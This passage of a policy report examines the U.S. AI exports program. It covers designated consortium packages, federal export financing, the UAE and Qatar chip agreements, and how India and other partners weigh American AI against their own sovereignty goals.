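The infrastructure may well come from a large cloud company. Salesforce launched Hyperforce in South Africa through Amazon Web Services in July 2026, and customers can store their data in Amazon's Cape Town region (Davison, 2026, *Salesforce announces general availability of Hyperforce in SA*). That launch was separate from the export package. If Amazon played the same role in the package and accounted for most of the hardware layer's value, it would have to join the consortium.

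A health ministry that buys the Salesforce package to answer patients' questions might get an Agentforce assistant that uses another company's model, with Informatica's tools controlling which records the assistant can read. The ministry might not need new chips or a new data center, so it could start quickly. The service would be harder to replace than the model, because the ministry's records and procedures would be connected to Salesforce's software. This kind of sale best fits Krishnan's argument about switching costs. But the U.S. government might have had little to do with the sale, since Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

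### What designation brings

A designated package can receive four kinds of help. U.S. officials can introduce the companies to foreign governments and argue for their bids. They can also present the package at events. The Bureau of Industry and Security can prioritize license applications connected with a sale. Commerce can refer the companies to federal lenders and coordinate the agencies involved. A package will get at least one of these when officials think it is in the American interest.

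Designation does not guarantee a license, financing, official backing for a particular bid, or a foreign buyer for the package. Commerce can also support another designated consortium, or a company outside the program, for the same contract.

Priority review may speed up the decision on a company's export license, but the license can still be denied. It helps most with chip exports to countries where a license is required. Since November, these have included Brazil and Indonesia, two of the markets IFP wants to prioritize. It does little for a company that sells software from a data center it already runs. The America First Policy Institute doubts that faster licensing and government advocacy are enough to persuade large AI companies to form consortia for strategic investments.

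The government also has limited staff for advocacy. The International Trade Administration works in 80 markets, so it has contacts in most places where a consortium might want to sell. But IFP warns that the government lacks the diplomatic and technical capacity to negotiate deals and influence regulation in every market. Officials spent a year in intensive talks before the May 2025 AI agreements with the United Arab Emirates, and IFP doubts that Commerce, the State Department and the White House science office could repeat that in dozens of countries. Officials will have to choose which of the 33 packages to spend their time promoting.

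### Money from the federal lenders

Suppose a consortium wants to build a $200 million data center in Ghana. Three agencies could help, each with a different part of the project. The America First Policy Institute gives these figures for what they have to spend:

| Agency | What it could do in Ghana | Its resources |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and Development Agency | Pay for a study of whether the site has enough customers and electricity, or bring Ghanaian officials to the United States to meet suppliers | $87 million budget for 2026 |
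| Export-Import Bank | Lend the buyer money for American servers, or guarantee a commercial bank's loan so that the buyer pays less interest | $100.2 billion in unused lending capacity in September 2025, a total rather than an annual amount |
| Development Finance Corporation | Lend to the project, buy a stake in it, or insure investors against expropriation, conflict and currency problems | $205 billion investment limit over six years |

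Private investors would still have to provide much of the money, since the Development Finance Corporation typically funds less than half of a project. AI exporters must also compete with other applicants for federal money. The Export-Import Bank has announced an "ExportAI Initiative", but it is unclear how much money the initiative will get, and the bank's chair has said he plans to use the bank's remaining lending capacity for critical minerals, nuclear energy and natural gas. When Congress renewed the Development Finance Corporation, it told the agency to focus on energy and critical minerals. The corporation has never committed more than $12 billion in a year, so the $205 billion limit is a poor guide to what it will spend.

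The America First Policy Institute therefore wants the president or Congress to reserve up to a quarter of the two larger agencies' limits, about $75 billion, for the program. That is far less than the $660 billion to $690 billion that the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure plan to spend in 2026. Export finance can help most where private lenders see too much political risk or the buyer cannot borrow cheaply, and it is not meant to match those companies' spending.

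Estimates of exports per dollar of federal support vary widely. IFP cites the Trade and Development Agency's audited figure of $231 in American exports for every dollar it spent in fiscal year 2024. The America First Policy Institute cites research that found $4.50 in additional exports for each dollar from the Export-Import Bank. The $231 figure is a poor guide to what more funding for the program would achieve because it may include sales that companies would have made anyway, whereas the $4.50 figure estimates only the exports that the financing caused.

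### From the menu to a sale

Once a package is on the menu, a foreign buyer still has to choose it, agree on a price and sign a contract with the companies. Some sales will also need an export license or a loan. In their main criticism of the program, Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that the government will use it at this stage for "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". CNAS similarly asked Commerce, in its comments to the department, to spend public money on strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

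The concern is reasonable, because American companies were already doing well abroad. IFP reports that by 2025 they accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States. If Microsoft wins a contract it would have won without help, Commerce can still announce a success.

But requiring companies to prove that they need help could lead Commerce to support bad projects. Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge that the deals that depend most on government support are also the most likely to produce projects with no sustainable business behind them. They propose that officials look for a serious customer in a country that both Washington and Beijing are courting, and for a use that would be costly to move to another supplier. Officials would also check the business plan, evidence that the buyer intends to go ahead, and the seller's record. In rare cases, Commerce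 and the Trade and Development Agency would write up what a foreign government wants, collect bids from American companies and let that government choose. Federal lenders would then support the winning bid.

On-demand consortia fit this approach better than pre-set ones because they start with a specific deal. When Commerce announced the 33 packages, it said on-demand applications would open on November 30. A company could then seek support for, say, a hospital's diagnostic software without assembling a full-stack package, and officials could ask why that sale needed their help.

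No award or signed sale under the program appears to have become public by early December 2026, less than three weeks after the first designations. The closest is a November 23 agreement to allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not mention the exports program or any designated package, so it would be wrong to count those chips as the program's first sale. The agreement also only permits the exports, and Qatar may buy fewer chips than the limit.

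## What partner countries are offered and how they have responded

No sale under the exports program has become public, so the best evidence of how other countries respond to Krishnan's strategy comes from agreements and talks outside the program. Trump announced the first big agreement, with the United Arab Emirates, in Abu Dhabi on May 15, 2025, two months before he signed Executive Order 14320. Within days, Krishnan was presenting the agreement as a template for other countries.

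### The agreement with the United Arab Emirates

The United States and the United Arab Emirates plan an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, is building it with American partners. Krishnan said the agreement had three parts: matching investment in the United States, American operation of most of the chips, and security checks.

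Krishnan thought the press had overlooked the UAE's matching investment in the United States. He said that for every megawatt of capacity built in the UAE, a megawatt must be built in the United States, and according to TBPN Digest, he meant new money rather than existing commitments. Official documents support the matching requirement but not the claim that the money must be new. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE will "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. But the White House also ties the agreement to a $1.4 trillion investment pledge that the UAE had made two months earlier, and a loan to a data center that an American company was already planning would seem to count toward the match.

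Krishnan said American companies would run the vast majority of the chips going to the UAE, which he counted as a gain in market share for American cloud companies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, saying in the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) that American companies would operate the data centers. The same announcement reserves the computing power for American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers", which could include G42. G42's share was to be 20% of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*.

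Krishnan said that physical checks on every chip would make smuggling impractical and that controls on remote access would keep out users from countries of concern. Sacks likewise said AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", The National (2025) reported. But a Chinese company could use chips in Abu Dhabi by renting a server over the internet, so the remote controls matter at least as much as the physical checks. Commerce later attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to G42's chips but did not publish them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Commerce to publish the requirements, partly so that other buyers would know what to expect.

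### What the UAE has received

The chips came slowly. Commerce approved the first several billion dollars' worth in the fall of 2025, and only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest as much in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). Those first licenses did not cover G42. In November 2025, Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that ratio, the campus's first gigawatt would need about 350,000. The UAE's ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, but Just Security found no figure for its size.

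Commerce then removed the main obstacle. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register rule that took effect on July 10, lets the Emirati government, two Emirati AI companies and a list of American ones receive advanced chips without a license. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, identifies the Emirati companies as G42 and Core42. Just Security calls this "near-unfettered access", while the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, since everyone else there still needs a license. Both descriptions are fair, but the exempt companies include the one building the campus and its main American customers.

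The July rule also weakened two of Krishnan's three parts. Commerce's explanation of the rule mentioned no limit on G42's share of the chips. Commerce had also imposed its security conditions through export licenses, which G42 no longer needs, as Just Security points out. Some of the remaining monitoring is voluntary. G42 is piloting a system that would let American partners see in real time who is using its chips, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

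In November, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security restored one compulsory limit by requiring a license to send advanced chips to data centers anywhere that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. G42's exemption does not override such restrictions.

Washington also kept some leverage over G42 and Core42, which must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply for approval again. Morgan Lewis notes that Commerce did not define the phrase. If American investors bought a majority of G42, its data centers might count as American-run even if the same managers in Abu Dhabi still ran them.

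After American and Israeli strikes in early 2026, Iran began firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the campus plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The project will probably become a network of data centers across the country, some of them underground, instead of a single site. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters expected the first 200 megawatts of the initial phase in 2026, while the embassy promises 500 megawatts for the campus that year. No report of an opening seems to have appeared by early December.

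The matching investment is the hardest part to check. In June 2026, Lutnick and his Emirati counterpart reviewed a report showing the UAE "significantly ahead" of its first-year targets, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy did not say how many megawatts the UAE has paid for in the United States, so outsiders cannot tell whether the country is meeting the commitment Krishnan described.

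The UAE has responded largely as Krishnan wanted. Reuters reports that it agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American technology, and its ambassador says, "We are not hedging." Just Security sees some hedging in an investment by MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, in a Paris data center built around the French developer Mistral. That is weak evidence, since a fund can invest in Mistral even if the Emirati government doesn't rely on Mistral's models.

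The UAE is an unusual test of the strategy, though, because few countries can offer $1.4 trillion of investment. Just Security also reports that before the November 2025 approvals, the Emirati national security adviser paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of his envoy Steve Witkoff. The purchase makes it harder to know how a country without such ties would have fared, but the timing does not prove that it influenced the Commerce Department.

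### Qatar

Under a similar agreement from November 2026, Qatar may import 300,000 chips. Up to 100,000 can go to QAI, its national AI company, and up to 200,000 to American-operated data centers in Qatar. That gives American operators two-thirds of the total, compared with the 80% planned for the UAE. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the agreement has rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, which the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor. The department mentions Qatari investment in the United States only as part of a broader economic deal from May 2025, and it doesn't mention a megawatt-for-megawatt commitment.

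The agreement is separate from the exports program. Commerce negotiated with a government over how many chips to allow, whereas the program starts with companies that propose packages. The two could still overlap if a designated consortium won a contract to equip one of the Qatari data centers.

### The case Krishnan made in New Delhi

India has less money to offer than the Gulf states, but it has far more engineers, and it has AI companies that want to build their own models. At the Indian government's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Krishnan said American companies would invest at least $600 billion in AI infrastructure and that allies such as India should build on it. "This does not mean giving up on strategic autonomy," he added, according to Business Today's *‘Brain drain is costly,’ laments Sridhar Vembu* (2026). Indian companies would supply the local languages and culture.

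Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, shared a clip of the speech and wrote that "brain drain is costly". Krishnan was born in Chennai, studied there, and became an American citizen in 2016. Vembu argued that India must keep its next generation of talent. People who might have built Indian alternatives left to build American products, so his point is an argument against treating India's dependence as permanent, though not against buying American chips now.

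Pawan Khera, a leader of the opposition Congress party, criticized the bargain as "American AI infrastructure, Indian data" and accused Krishnan of treating India as a "puppet state", according to NewsX (2026). Krishnan had not put it so crudely, and Khera was mainly criticizing Prime Minister Narendra Modi for not objecting. But Khera's worry about data has some basis. Chavez, a technology policy expert who once worked for Google and Microsoft, explains in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) that the CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel a company under U.S. jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. A ministry's records could therefore be exposed even in Mumbai if an American cloud company held them. Encrypting the records with keys that only the ministry holds would limit what the company could hand over, but American authorities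 would still have the legal power to demand them.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry and a different person from Sriram Krishnan, told the summit that countries should not become "tied down to just one dependence", according to Digital Watch's *Partnering on American AI Exports Powering the Future* (2026). He was speaking on a panel about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance that India had just joined, so he was hardly telling India to avoid the United States. But he did want several trusted suppliers, which is a different goal from having American companies supply most of the stack.

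### Two meanings of sovereignty

Governments often say they want "sovereign AI", meaning national control over the AI they depend on. Chavez counted nearly 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries by January 2026, up from about 40 in roughly 30 countries in 2024. Governments disagree about how much control is enough. India's IT ministry defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to "independently develop and manage AI technologies".

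Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, offered a less demanding definition in New Delhi. He said a country is truly sovereign if it owns "best-in-class technology", uses it to help its own citizens and decides its own future. A country that buys an American data center and runs it under its own laws could meet this definition without developing anything. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) likewise describes a fully national stack as infeasible for most countries and recommends that they diversify their suppliers and make their systems work together.

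Kratsios promised that the United States would work with local technologies, data and languages "rather than imposing global standards or pursuing vendor-lock-in". His message was softer than that of Executive Order 14320, whose goal is for the world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models.

He also announced two measures to help partners build their own AI. Under the National Champions Initiative, Commerce will include partner countries' leading AI companies in packages customized for those countries. An Indian package might combine American chips with a model from Sarvam, an Indian developer whose new model Sriram Krishnan praised at the summit. However, Commerce's April rules allow foreign proprietary models only in exceptional cases.

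The Tech Corps is a new part of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers to help countries that buy American AI use it in public services. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) calls it the U.S. Tech Prosperity Corps. Volunteers might, for example, help a health ministry connect a diagnostic program it has bought to its clinics' records. That would help a poor country use AI sooner, but it would also tie more of its public services to American products.

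### Can there be switching costs without lock-in?

Krishnan's argument depends on customers finding it expensive to leave, so it seems to contradict what Kratsios promised. The most charitable reading is that Kratsios was rejecting deliberate restrictions, such as a contract that stops a ministry from moving its data or a cloud service that runs only one company's models, while Krishnan was describing costs that customers take on by choice. A hospital chain could own its servers, keep its records at home and choose among models, yet after ten years have so much software written for Nvidia chips that it would never switch.

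On this reading, both men can be right. Krishnan said at the summit that a country could pick which part of the stack to build on. But a government that fears dependence will care about the cost of leaving, whether or not anyone planned it. If Krishnan is right that this cost becomes prohibitive, partners will lose much of their freedom to choose chips and will keep it mainly for models.

Kratsios also told the summit, "They build it; it's yours." That fits badly with the Gulf agreements, in which the US government wanted American companies to operate most of the chips, so that a partner could own a building but not control the computers inside.

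Chavez suggests that Washington could make its offer more credible by stating when it might suspend a service and by giving customers a practical right to move their systems elsewhere if American policy changed. In February 2026 he found neither commitment in the administration's public statements, nor any guarantee of uninterrupted access to the most advanced American AI. The two commitments would make American technology safer to buy, but they would also reduce the switching costs and government control that make market share valuable to Krishnan. The administration has to decide how much of each to give up.

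India soon had a reason to want such guarantees. In June 2026, it was among the first countries to get expanded access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Later that month, the White House blocked all foreign access to Mythos and Fable, according to Jaishankar and Bean in *Overcoming Hurdles in U.S.-India AI Infrastructure Cooperation*. In November, Commerce added license requirements for chips going to five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, which further limits the promise of easier access.

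### India's mixed stack

India had already chosen a mixture of American and domestic technology, in which American chips remain central. But the government decides who gets subsidized computing power through its national program, the IndiaAI Mission, which draws on several providers. It also runs AIKosha, a collection of datasets with access controls, and funds Indian-language models from Sarvam and the BharatGen project.

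Chavez calls this a "hybrid sovereignty posture" and says Indian officials have been clear that they want to depend less on foreign AI infrastructure and to have control over data, privacy, and models that suit local needs. For example, Brookings notes that India is trying to make public services work across 22 languages, and an American developer may have little commercial reason to serve the smaller ones well. India's approach leaves it dependent on Nvidia for now, but if it lost access to an American model, it would still have its datasets and its own models.

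Krishnan has partly succeeded in India, which is building on American infrastructure, as he asked, but also using public money to develop competitors to American models. The exports program has had little to do with this. Jaishankar and Bean report that Google is investing $15 billion in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, Microsoft is investing $17.5 billion in Indian cloud and AI infrastructure over four years, and Amazon has committed $35 billion by 2030. Chavez doubts that a government-backed package would add much in a market like India's, and warns that it could slow sales by turning ordinary business deals into political ones. He thinks the program would be more useful in poorer countries that want AI infrastructure but struggle to pay for it, and where Chinese companies already offer affordable systems.
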